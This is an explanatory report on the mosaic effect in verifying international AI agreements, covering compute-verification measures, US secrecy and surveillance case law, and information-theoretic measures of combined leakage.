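# The mosaic effect in AI verification: what low-sensitivity data reveal when combined

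## What the mosaic effect is and what AI verification would collect

The mosaic effect is the possibility that pieces of information that reveal little separately will reveal something sensitive when combined. The name refers to a picture made from small tiles, none of which shows anything by itself. The idea developed in American intelligence work and secrecy law and later spread to privacy research, where the usual worry is that joining two harmless databases on a shared detail will identify a person whom neither identifies alone.

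For example, an office employee might take a Tuesday morning off for the dentist. The same week, she asks the personnel department how many days of holiday she has left, and a colleague notices that she has rewritten her profile on a professional networking site. Each fact has an ordinary explanation, and she would probably not think to hide any of them. But a manager who learns all three will suspect that she is about to resign. If he also knows that a competitor holds its interviews on Tuesdays, he may guess where she is going. The interview schedule is side information, meaning whatever an observer already knows from elsewhere. The manager may still be wrong, since she may really have gone to the dentist. But the combined facts change the odds that she is leaving, and information theory can express the size of that change in bits.

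The effect matters for arms control in artificial intelligence. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor the development of the most powerful AI systems. A state is unlikely to sign one unless it can check that the others comply, and checking requires data. The verifier is the state or body that does the checking, and the monitored party is the state, laboratory or data-centre operator being checked. Monitored parties have commercial and military reasons to keep their source code and finished models from a verifier, so less sensitive data are attractive, such as electricity readings, chip shipment records, headcounts and test scores. Each of these may well be harmless alone, but they may not be once a single verifier holds all of them.

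### A reference agreement

Suppose two rival states sign a simple agreement about training, the process by which an AI model acquires its abilities from data. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the agreement, a laboratory that plans a run above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP must declare it beforehand, naming the site and dates but not the exact compute. Each state must also register its large data centres, and the verifier may collect agreed kinds of data about them. Each of these sources of data is called a verification measure.

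A verifier must confirm that declared uses of computing power are what the monitored party claims, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinction. The second task accounts for most of the demand for data. A verifier can check a declared run by concentrating on that run, but to show that no other run took place, it needs some account of everything else the chips were doing.

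Published drafts go further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The milder agreement would still raise the mosaic problem, because verifying declarations of large training runs takes much the same data as verifying a ban on them.

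### What a verifier could collect

The early catalogue by Wasil and colleagues has ten methods in three groups, sorted by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Group | Methods | What the verifier would obtain |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means, which need no consent from the monitored state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Images and heat signatures of buildings, insiders' accounts, power consumption, hardware imports, large payments |
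| Access-dependent methods, which need that state's permission | Inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers | Chip identifiers and activity logs, production volumes, training records, interviews, possibly code |
| Hardware-dependent methods, which need rules for chip makers | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | The whereabouts of each chip, automatic alerts about unauthorised use |

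The first label usually refers to a state's own satellites and sensors, but the catalogue also applies it to informants and bank transfers. Several of the methods work only when data sources are combined. For customs data, the catalogue's sign of cheating is a surge of chip imports into a region, far beyond the known needs of the declared facilities there. An analyst can see that surplus only by comparing the customs data with the declarations. In the precedent for energy monitoring, economists likewise compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated.

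Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, sort their six approaches to verification by where the evidence comes from. One approach uses security features inside AI chips, which could log traces of what each chip did. Two more use devices outside the chips, namely taps that intercept the data passing between them and analogue sensors such as power meters. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They argue that a full version of any one approach could verify compliance on its own, but they recommend combining several. Wasil and colleagues make a similar case, comparing verification methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the strengths of one cover the holes in another.

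Each layer in the stack gives the verifier another view of the same activity by the monitored party. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access, and they warn that verification without restraint could compromise it. But their definition fits theft better than inference. A regime could prevent all unauthorised access to files and still allow the verifier to work out when a laboratory trains and on how many chips. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and they say that many of the technologies in it do not yet exist or have not faced a serious attack.

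A power trace records the electricity that a chip, a rack of servers or a whole data centre draws over time. Wasil and colleagues expect that a verifier could convert a decent measurement of a site's total energy use into an approximate count of operations, though coarse readings might catch only large violations. Identifying the kind of work is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings and similar measurements could do it reliably if a state is trying to disguise the work. They think it more feasible if the verifier also gets temporary access to code, because it would then have correctly labelled examples to learn from.

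Chip shipment records list the model, quantity, seller, destination and date. Staffing declarations would state how many people a laboratory employs and on what kinds of work. Wasil and colleagues do not list such declarations and rely instead on whistleblowers and on inspectors' interviews with key staff, but inspectors could compare those interviews with a declared headcount.

Evaluation scores are a model's results on standard tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test that measures how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. A score is a single number, but the verifier has to know that it came from the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the chip, where the parties could confirm that the code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) match those in use.

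Chip attestation is a signed or tamper-evident statement that hardware issues about itself, for instance about what it ran or where it is. In the location version, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the response times limit how far it can be from each server. Scher and Thiergart count it as an advantage that this might reveal only a general location. The weak point is the chip's private cryptographic key, since anyone who extracted it could fake the answer. Data of this kind are already collected, though for export control and not under any AI agreement. Fleet Intelligence, a tool from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips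 to install it, so that the company can confirm each chip's identity and location when American export officials inspect.

Declarations could become far more detailed than these. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out what such a register might hold. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours, type of chip, user, model and data, and would publish only a breakdown by purpose. In their example, research to advance capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, and argue that further auditing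 could hold the error to about 6%. Auditors of the full log could see which engineer launched which job, and on what data.

### The secrets at stake

Rival laboratories would want to know a model's architecture, meaning the network's size and the arrangement of its parts, because it would spare them experiments. They would probably want algorithmic methods more, meaning the training recipes and efficiency improvements that get more ability from each operation. A laboratory short of chips would gain the most from these methods, since they partly replace hardware. Competitors and investors would want to know training compute because it indicates how much a developer spent and, when combined with the finished model's test scores, how good the developer's methods are.

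An experiment schedule records when large runs start, fail and finish. A competitor could use it to time a product release, and a hostile intelligence service could use it to time an intrusion. Undisclosed capability is anything a model can do that its developer has not announced, such as finding unknown flaws in software. An adversary's military planners would value knowing about that most.

National computing capacity, the number and quality of AI chips a country can use, is a state's secret more than a laboratory's. Officials already look at trade data for signs of it. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip while China tried to build its own, and said he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,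 Bessent says*.

In the reference agreement, the verifier or a government with a seat on the verifying body has the strongest interest in most of these secrets. This is one reason why Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats talks between Washington and Beijing as vulnerable to worries about access, verification and security, whatever the merits of any rule.

A calculation with invented figures shows how a compliance check can reveal a laboratory's training compute. A registered data centre draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, which makes about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. A verifier that does not know which chips are inside might assume anything from 10¹¹ to 10¹² useful operations per joule, which gives a total between 7.8 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold of 10²⁶ lies inside that range, so the verifier cannot tell from the meter alone whether the laboratory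 should have declared a run. If the verifier then learns the chip model from shipment records, it can use public specifications to narrow the efficiency to within 20% of 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The total becomes 1.9 to 2.8 × 10²⁶. If the site worked on one run throughout, that run crossed the threshold. The verifier also now knows the run's training compute to within 20%, a figure that the agreement did not require anyone to disclose and that neither the meter readings nor the shipment records contained.

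### Where AI agreements stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement with binding verification of AI development appears to be in force. The best-known arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary American agreement that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the accord is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirements. The companies commit to maintaining internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

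The United States and China are discussing AI but have no arrangement for inspections. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, and both are confidence-building measures like the Cold War hotline of 1963. In November, after a meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China is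 also the depositary of the agreement founding WAICO, a new intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation with 38 signatories. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian report on the founding agreement, lists the organisation's tasks as exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies and conducting joint research, with no mention of verification.

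Some jurisdictions, including the European Union, have binding rules on AI. Tam's survey of American law, *United States*, lists California's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, in effect since January 2026, and Illinois's requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. These rules make companies report to the public or to domestic authorities, but they do not let a rival government install monitoring equipment in a data centre.

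The tools are not ready either. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

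Nobody has yet observed whether a verifier can assemble a secret from data collected under an AI agreement, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Court records and classification rules document several decades of argument over combined information. The mathematics of disclosure gives exact conditions under which observations reveal more, or less, together than the sum of what each reveals alone. Experimenters have tried to recover hidden facts from power traces, model outputs and scattered fragments in the laboratory, and outside analysts have tried something similar with public records of real companies and facilities. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have long pooled sensitive data from states that distrust one another, and draft AI treaties include plans to do the same.

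## How courts and classification rules have treated combined information

American courts have considered the mosaic argument in disputes over government secrecy since 1972. An agency would refuse to release a harmless-looking item, arguing that a foreign intelligence service could combine it with others, often ones the judge could not see. A laboratory under an AI agreement would be making the same argument if it refused to hand over a power trace because the verifier already had the shipment records. The court cases give a fair idea of what happens when one side must rely on the other's account of what the combined information would reveal.

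### From Marchetti to Sims

Victor Marchetti, who worked for the Central Intelligence Agency from 1955 to 1969, sent an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers in 1972 and was planning a book. The government said the article contained classified information about intelligence sources, methods and operations, and it sued to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed on joining. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept him under an order to submit his writing to the agency before publication. The judges limited the order to classified information that was not already public and gave the agency thirty days to answer each submission.

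The government relied on the contract. The court itself introduced the idea of combined information, as a reason for judges not to second-guess classifications. Chief Judge Haynsworth wrote that the significance of one item often depends on knowledge of many others, and that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view. He concluded that judges could never learn enough about foreign intelligence to review such decisions well. Judge Craven agreed with the outcome but not with a flat rule against review. He would have presumed each classification reasonable and let a challenger overturn it with clear and convincing evidence. Later courts repeatedly quoted Haynsworth's passage, though he had not applied it to any particular item in Marchetti's article.

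A later case dealt with specific items. Marchetti wrote his book with John Marks, a former State Department employee, and the CIA demanded 339 deletions. It had dropped about half of these demands by the time of the trial, which suggests that many of them mattered little. Four deputy directors defended the remaining 168, and the trial judge found proof of classification for only 26. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), the same Fourth Circuit judges rejected that result. They held that the government had only to show that an item was of a kind the rules protect and that it came from a document bearing a classification stamp.

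The authors had also offered magazine articles to show that some of the material was already in print. The court answered that classified information stays secret until the government officially discloses it, because readers discount a rumour but believe an insider who confirms it. This is right as a point about evidence, since confirmation can make a claim more credible even when it adds no new content. But the rule can also lead to odd results. The press report *Federal Court Supports CIA on 1974 Knopf Book* describes a later ruling on deletion number 171, which concerned an American listening post in a friendly country. Congressional hearings and news articles had already placed the post at Sidi Yahia in Morocco. The judge upheld the deletion even though he named the town in his own opinion.

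The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) contains the most detailed account of how separate pieces of information might fit together. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over two programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In MINARET the agency searched foreign signals for names on watchlists, which at the time included about 1,200 Americans. In SHAMROCK it took copies of telegrams entering or leaving the United States. The government refused to tell the plaintiffs whether the NSA had acquired their messages, claiming that the answers would expose how the agency collected and analysed communications.

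The judges reasoned that a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs would know which route each message had taken. If it then learned whose messages the NSA had and whose it did not, it could work out which circuits the agency was watching. If, for example, six plaintiffs had written to the same office in Hanoi, three by one cable route and three by another, and the NSA admitted to having only the messages sent by the first route, the office would probably stop using that route. It would have learned much less from a single answer, because one message can be caught or missed for many reasons. The court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from "bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information", quoted *Marchetti*, and upheld the refusal for both programmes.

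The *Halkin* plaintiffs pointed out that no harm to national security had followed when the government admitted, in a different lawsuit, that the NSA had acquired six messages of a plaintiff named Jabara. That admission was the closest thing the judges had to a test of whether disclosure causes harm, but they treated it as irrelevant because the government may disclose in one case and refuse in another. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that Congress had already made a great deal about SHAMROCK public. He and the three panel judges had all read the government's secret affidavits. The panel found that the affidavits strengthened the government's claim, and Bazelon accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief". Because the affidavits were secret, nobody outside the court could tell who was right.

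The Supreme Court's decision in *CIA v. Sims* (1985) made the reasoning binding on every federal court. From 1953 to 1966 the CIA funded MKULTRA, a programme of research into controlling human behaviour that included giving drugs to people without their knowledge. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part. In 1977 a lawyer and a physician requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts and the names of the 59 institutions that had agreed to be named, but withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all the researchers.

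In this case the CIA wanted to keep researchers' identities secret, and it argued that someone who knew the field could often deduce them from the names of their institutions. The argument is plausible, especially as the grant proposals were already public. A reader who knows a study's topic and which college carried it out may need little more than an old staff list to identify the researchers. The Court accepted the claim as reasonable and said that the agency's director deserved great deference because he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. It added that merely explaining why an item must stay secret could give information to a foreign intelligence service.

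The Court had weak evidence that naming the institutions would expose their researchers. The affidavit it quoted warned of a different harm, damage to the CIA's arrangements with the institutions. If identifying researchers this way was as easy as the CIA claimed, an outsider could have tried it with the 59 institutions already known, but the Court did not ask whether anyone had. The Justice Department has since noted that the CIA had declassified the information years before. The CIA won under a 1947 statute that protects intelligence sources whether or not the information about them is classified.

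### The rule on compilations

The executive branch has its own rule for combined information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs how American officials classify documents. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) explains that an authorised official must ordinarily find that the information falls into one of eight protected categories and that disclosing it could be expected to damage national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage.

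Under section 1.7(e) of the executive order on classification, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The government's implementing rules also require written instructions with the document, stating when its parts together are classified and when they are not.

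Twelve military bases might each publish unclassified figures for their monthly fuel deliveries. A table of all twelve over a year might show that two bases near one border have tripled their stocks while the others have stayed level. To classify the table, an official would have to name the pattern and describe the damage from revealing it, which she could not do if one of the bases had already announced the build-up. Officials can apply similar reasoning to information that is already classified, for example by marking a full list of a weapon's capabilities Top Secret when each capability alone is Secret.

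The compilation rule is narrower than the argument that succeeded in *Sims*. It applies to an existing document, so a colleague with the right clearance can check whether the relationship is there. In *Sims* the CIA withheld a single item because of what unknown readers might add to it. President Reagan's 1982 order came closer to the *Sims* approach, since it let officials consider the damage an item might do in the context of other information. The compilation rule is also weak because the twelve fuel figures stay public after the table becomes secret, so anyone with a spreadsheet can rebuild it.

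The order still appears to be in force as of late 2026. It is the latest in a series of presidential orders on classification going back to 1951, and a president can replace it without a vote in Congress.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In most of these cases the government warned that someone might assemble the pieces, and in 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, did so. He was writing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine published in Wisconsin. He read encyclopaedias and technical literature, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry, testing each version of his explanation on the next person who would talk to him. The magazine sent part of the draft to the Department of Energy for checking. The department asked it not to publish, and the government then went to court.

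In 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. The magazine replied that everything in the article came from open sources. The government largely conceded that much of the material was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had previously published in combination. Judge Robert Warren agreed in March and forbade publication. He did not think the article would let a reader build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by sparing it some dead ends.

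The case never reached a final judgment. That September, while an appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the suit, and the article appeared in the November issue.

Morland's article is better evidence for the mosaic effect than anything in *Halkin* or *Sims*, because an outsider assembled the information and the government's own experts treated the result as a secret. But it is not a clean test, because Morland also relied on interviews, which were not public documents, and an engineer's reaction to a wrong guess may have taught him more than published sources did. He also got part of the mechanism wrong and later published a correction. Perhaps the most useful confirmation came from the lawsuit, since readers could infer from it that the article was close enough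 to the truth to be worth suppressing. No country is publicly known to have built a weapon sooner because of the article.

### Claims that nobody can refute

Mosaic claims became more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts how the government used them to withhold information about hundreds of people detained in the investigation and to close immigration hearings to the press. In the hearings case, an appeals court reasoned that facts presented in public could help terrorists change their methods, and that facts missing from the hearings could show them what investigators had not yet found. Both are possible, but together these arguments justify closing any hearing, whatever is said in it.

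David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made this the centre of a long critique in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted the theory as essentially valid, because small facts do gain meaning in combination, but he objected to how it was used. An agency can claim that someone might combine an item with other information without saying who that person is, what else they know or what the combination would reveal. No evidence could then prove the agency wrong, and it could make the same claim about almost any document. Pozen found only one FOIA case in more than thirty years in which a court had rejected a mosaic defence. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely, although most precedent was against this.

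A low rate of rejection does not prove that the claims were bad, since the agencies might usually be right. But if the claims cannot be tested, the agencies would win either way, so an observer can learn almost nothing from their record in court about how strong the effect is.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a description but becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise be free to speak, or collecting information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. The last of these uses matters most for a verifier. If any piece of information might matter in combination, a collector has a reason to gather every piece, and the owner has an equally good reason to refuse. The theory alone is not enough to decide which of them should prevail.

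There is a serious case for deferring to the agencies. A judge sees one document, while an intelligence service may know which other pieces an adversary already has, and it can hardly explain its concern without describing them. A court that wrongly withholds a document can also order its release later, but it cannot recall a published secret. Bazelon answered in *Halkin* that judges handle difficult technical questions all the time and that Congress had told them to decide these afresh. In 1974 Congress had amended FOIA so that judges could inspect classified records in private, with the burden of proof on the agency. The two sides disagree about whether private inspection can work. If a judge with the documents and a good adviser can tell a real mosaic from an imaginary one, the case for deference is much weaker.

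One long lawsuit suggests that inspection does find mistakes. In 1981 *The Washington Post* requested records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the Defense Department withheld many of them in whole or in part. Seven years into the litigation, a court-appointed expert examined a sample, and the department agreed to look again. Perlin reports that it then released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news story. The department's submissions to the court had not disclosed that the withheld material included a news story. The expert had caught careless classification, which is easier to spot than a false claim about combined facts.

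Perlin also studied how courts review the withholding of classified records in general. She judged whether the written declarations that agencies submit under FOIA's exemption for such records were adequate, then compared her judgments with the outcomes. Courts upheld the government in 76.2% of the cases in which its submissions were substandard, and the quality of the submissions had no statistically significant effect on who won. Her figures cover classified records of every kind, so they bear on mosaic claims only indirectly, and some of the records that agencies defended poorly may have deserved protection. The figures do show that judges seldom required an adequate submission before ruling for the government. Perlin proposes that agencies state the probability that disclosure would cause damage. This would at least commit an agency to a specific estimate, and an overseer could check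 over many cases whether its estimates were inflated.

### The same reasoning against surveillance

From 2010, courts began to use the argument to protect people whose data the government had collected. In *United States v. Maynard*, police had attached a GPS tracker to the car of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom they suspected of dealing cocaine, and followed it for 28 days without a valid warrant. The government argued that anyone could have watched him drive on public roads. The D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Halkin*, replied that no stranger would watch every trip for a month, and that the trips together reveal things that no single trip does. The judges observed that one visit to a gynaecologist tells little about a woman, but that a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests she is pregnant. They cited the secrecy cases in support and overturned Jones's conviction.

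The facts of *Maynard* are more useful here than the legal rule. Prosecutors combined the tracker data with records of Jones's mobile phone calls to persuade a jury that he was running a drug operation. Unlike the CIA in *Sims*, they did the combining themselves, in open court. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2012 because the police had physically attached a device to the car, but five of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions expressing concern about long-term monitoring itself.

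In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court itself went further, deciding by five votes to four that the government generally needs a warrant for a phone's location records, because together they give a detailed account of a person's movements. The government had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, nearly 13,000 location points, and had used some of them to place him near a series of robberies. Under older law he had no claim to privacy in records that his phone company held. The Court held that seven days of data were enough to require a warrant and declined to say whether a shorter period would be.

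Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, has asked how a court can know when a mosaic has formed. The seven days of location records in Carpenter show the difficulty, because nothing in particular happens to a person's privacy between the sixth day and the seventh. An AI agreement would face the same problem with a power meter, since one day of readings may reveal little and a year of them may show every large training run. The surveillance cases also show that a mosaic can form from many records of the same type, which gets little attention in the secrecy cases. The location points in Carpenter all came from one type of record and were revealing because there were so many of them.

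Of the cases discussed here, only *Maynard*, *Carpenter* and the *Progressive* affair involved someone demonstrably combining the pieces. In the others, an official said it could be done, and a judge either deferred or, less often, objected. These three examples show that ordinary facts can combine to reveal something a government or a defendant would want to hide, but not how often this happens or how much any one piece adds. Prosecutors choose their best cases for trial, and nobody keeps track of analysts who collected fragments and learned nothing. A laboratory that refuses a meter reading on mosaic grounds might therefore be describing a real danger or hiding a violation. Unless someone tries to combine the data, a verifier would have no better way to tell than the judges in *Halkin* had.

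## The mathematics of combined disclosure

The judges in the secrecy cases had no unit for measuring how much one document would add to what an adversary already knew. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides one. To use it, an analyst must specify the secret, its possible values and how likely each value seems beforehand.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a secret. If the secret S takes each value s with probability p(s), its entropy in bits is

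H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

When all values of a secret are equally likely, its entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. A secret with eight equally likely values has 3 bits of entropy, and an observer could find it with three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others. If one of two values has a probability of 90%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because an observer who guesses the more likely value will usually be right.

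An observation Y, such as a meter reading, changes the odds. H(S|Y) stands for the entropy that remains, on average, once the observer has seen Y. The reduction is the mutual information between the two, and it is the most common measure of leakage:

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y).

Suppose a data centre is equally likely to have any of eight sizes. A photograph that shows whether it is one of the four larger sizes halves the possibilities, so it leaks 1 bit. The average leak, called mutual information, is never negative, although a single surprising reading can leave an observer less certain than before.

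For two observations, the joint leakage is H(S) − H(S|Y₁,Y₂). Subtracting H(S|Y₁) and adding it back gives the chain rule:

I(S;Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂|Y₁).

The last term is the marginal leakage of the second observation, or how much it adds for someone who already has the first. The rule holds for any secret and any observations. Reversing the order of the observations gives the same total but may split it differently, so the share of a leak due to one measure often depends on the order. Side information is treated the same way, as something the observer has before the first reading.

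The marginal leakage, I(S;Y₂|Y₁), can be larger or smaller than I(S;Y₂), the leakage from the second observation alone. The chain rule does not relate these two quantities, and the mosaic effect concerns the cases where the marginal leakage is larger.

### The smallest mosaic

Let A and B be the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let the secret S be whether they differ.

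| A | B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

The secret initially has 1 bit of entropy. An observer who learns that A is 0 can rule out the bottom two rows, but one of the remaining rows has "no" and the other "yes", so the odds are still even. The same happens if A is 1, or if the observer learns only B. Each disclosure alone therefore leaks 0 bits. An observer with both can read off the answer, so the joint leakage is 1 bit. By the chain rule, whichever disclosure comes second leaks the full bit.

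Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, construct the same case starting from the secret. They take a secret bit, publish a random bit, and then publish whether the two differ. Cryptographers use this method to split a secret between two people, who must cooperate to recover it. The method extends to any number of pieces. If the secret is whether the sum of twenty random bits is odd, any nineteen of the bits leak nothing about it, but all twenty together reveal it. An analyst who checked every pair of disclosures, or every group of ten, would find no leak.

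If a second observation is a copy of the first, its marginal leakage is 0 bits, however revealing the first one was. For example, if a data-centre operator sends the same meter log to two departments of the verifier, adding the two logs' separate leakages would count the same information twice.

### When leakages add up

Most pairs of measures lie somewhere between these extremes. At least when disclosure is measured by mutual information, two observations produce no mosaic effect if they are independent given the secret. This means that for any fixed value of the secret, knowing the error in one reading doesn't help predict the error in the other. Two thermometers in the same room satisfy this condition if each has its own random error.

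The proof applies the chain rule twice. What S and Y₁ together reveal about Y₂ can be expanded in either order:

I(Y₂;S) + I(Y₂;Y₁|S) = I(Y₂;Y₁) + I(Y₂;S|Y₁).

The last term is the marginal leakage of Y₂. Solving for it and putting the result into the chain rule gives

I(S;Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂) + I(Y₁;Y₂|S) − I(Y₁;Y₂).

If the observations are independent given S, the third term on the right is zero. The fourth cannot raise the total, because mutual information is never negative. So the joint leakage cannot exceed the sum of the separate leakages. Kawamoto and colleagues prove this for any prior probabilities of S and any number of observations.

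For example, let the secret be a fair coin toss and let each reading report it correctly 90% of the time. One reading leaks 0.53 bits. Two readings together leak 0.74 bits, well below the sum of 1.06, because the second mostly confirms the first.

The same equation accounts for the coin example. A and B are unrelated, so the fourth term is zero, but once S is known, A determines B, so the third term is 1 bit. The combined leakage can exceed the sum of the separate leakages only if the readings are related in some way that the secret does not explain. A second unknown must obscure one reading, and the other reading must help remove it. In the coin example, the second unknown is A itself, so B reveals nothing about S until A is disclosed. In the earlier calculation of training compute, the second unknown was the efficiency of the chips, which the shipment records supplied.

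So an analyst looking for a mosaic effect can ask what missing quantity keeps each measure from being informative, and then whether another measure supplies it. This is a much shorter search than trying every combination, but it requires knowing how the readings are produced.

The sum of each measure's leakage about a secret is not an upper bound on what the measures together reveal about it. In the coin example, the sum is 0 bits but the joint leakage is 1 bit. Monitored parties therefore cannot use this simpler method to promise a limit on what a verifier could learn.

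A sum does work if the analyst measures leakage about something larger. Let X be the complete internal record, covering every job, every chip and anything else that influences more than one reading. Assume that once X is fixed, the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. The result just proved then applies with X in the place of S. If someone can compute the secret S from X, the readings depend on S only through X, so they cannot reveal more about S than they do about X. Together these two facts give

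I(S;Y₁,…,Yₙ) ≤ I(X;Y₁) + … + I(X;Yₙ).

In the coin example, X is the pair (A, B). Each disclosure leaks 1 bit about the pair, so the bound is 2 bits, which is above the 1 bit they jointly leak about S. The bound covers every secret that anyone could compute from the record, including those the laboratory did not think to protect.

The bound is safe but can be very loose, because most of what a reading reveals about X may have nothing to do with the secret. If each of the 8,760 hourly power readings in a year reveals just 1 bit about X, the bound is 8,760 bits. A secret with 32 equally likely values contains only 5 bits, so the bound rules out nothing. It is useful mainly for coarse measures, since ten yes-or-no answers cannot reveal more than 10 bits about anything. The bound also fails if X leaves out a shared influence. Hot weather raises the cooling load at two sites at once, so an analyst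 who omits the weather from X would wrongly treat the two meters as independent.

### Measures based on guessing

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even for a system that sometimes reveals an entire secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two faulty systems handle a random 64-bit key. The first publishes the whole key if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the first nine bits of the key. Measured by mutual information, the second system leaks slightly more, 9 bits against about 8.2. But the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while someone who sees the second's output has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the rest of the key.

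Min-entropy leakage avoids this by comparing an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after the observation. If P(y|x) is the probability of reading y when the secret is x, the two chances are

V(before) = maxₓ p(x) and V(after) = Σ_y maxₓ p(x) P(y|x),

and the leakage is log₂ of V(after) divided by V(before). For the faulty systems this gives about 61 bits and 9 bits, which matches the damage.

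A competitor may not need the exact answer. Mário Alvim and his colleagues introduced g-leakage in 2012 to cover such cases. It uses a gain function g(w,x), ranging from 0 to 1, that measures how useful the guess w is when the truth is x. The function could give full credit for any estimate of training compute within 20%, or for a correct answer within three tries. The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the observer's best expected gain after the observation to the best expected gain before it. Min-entropy leakage is the special case where only an exact guess counts.

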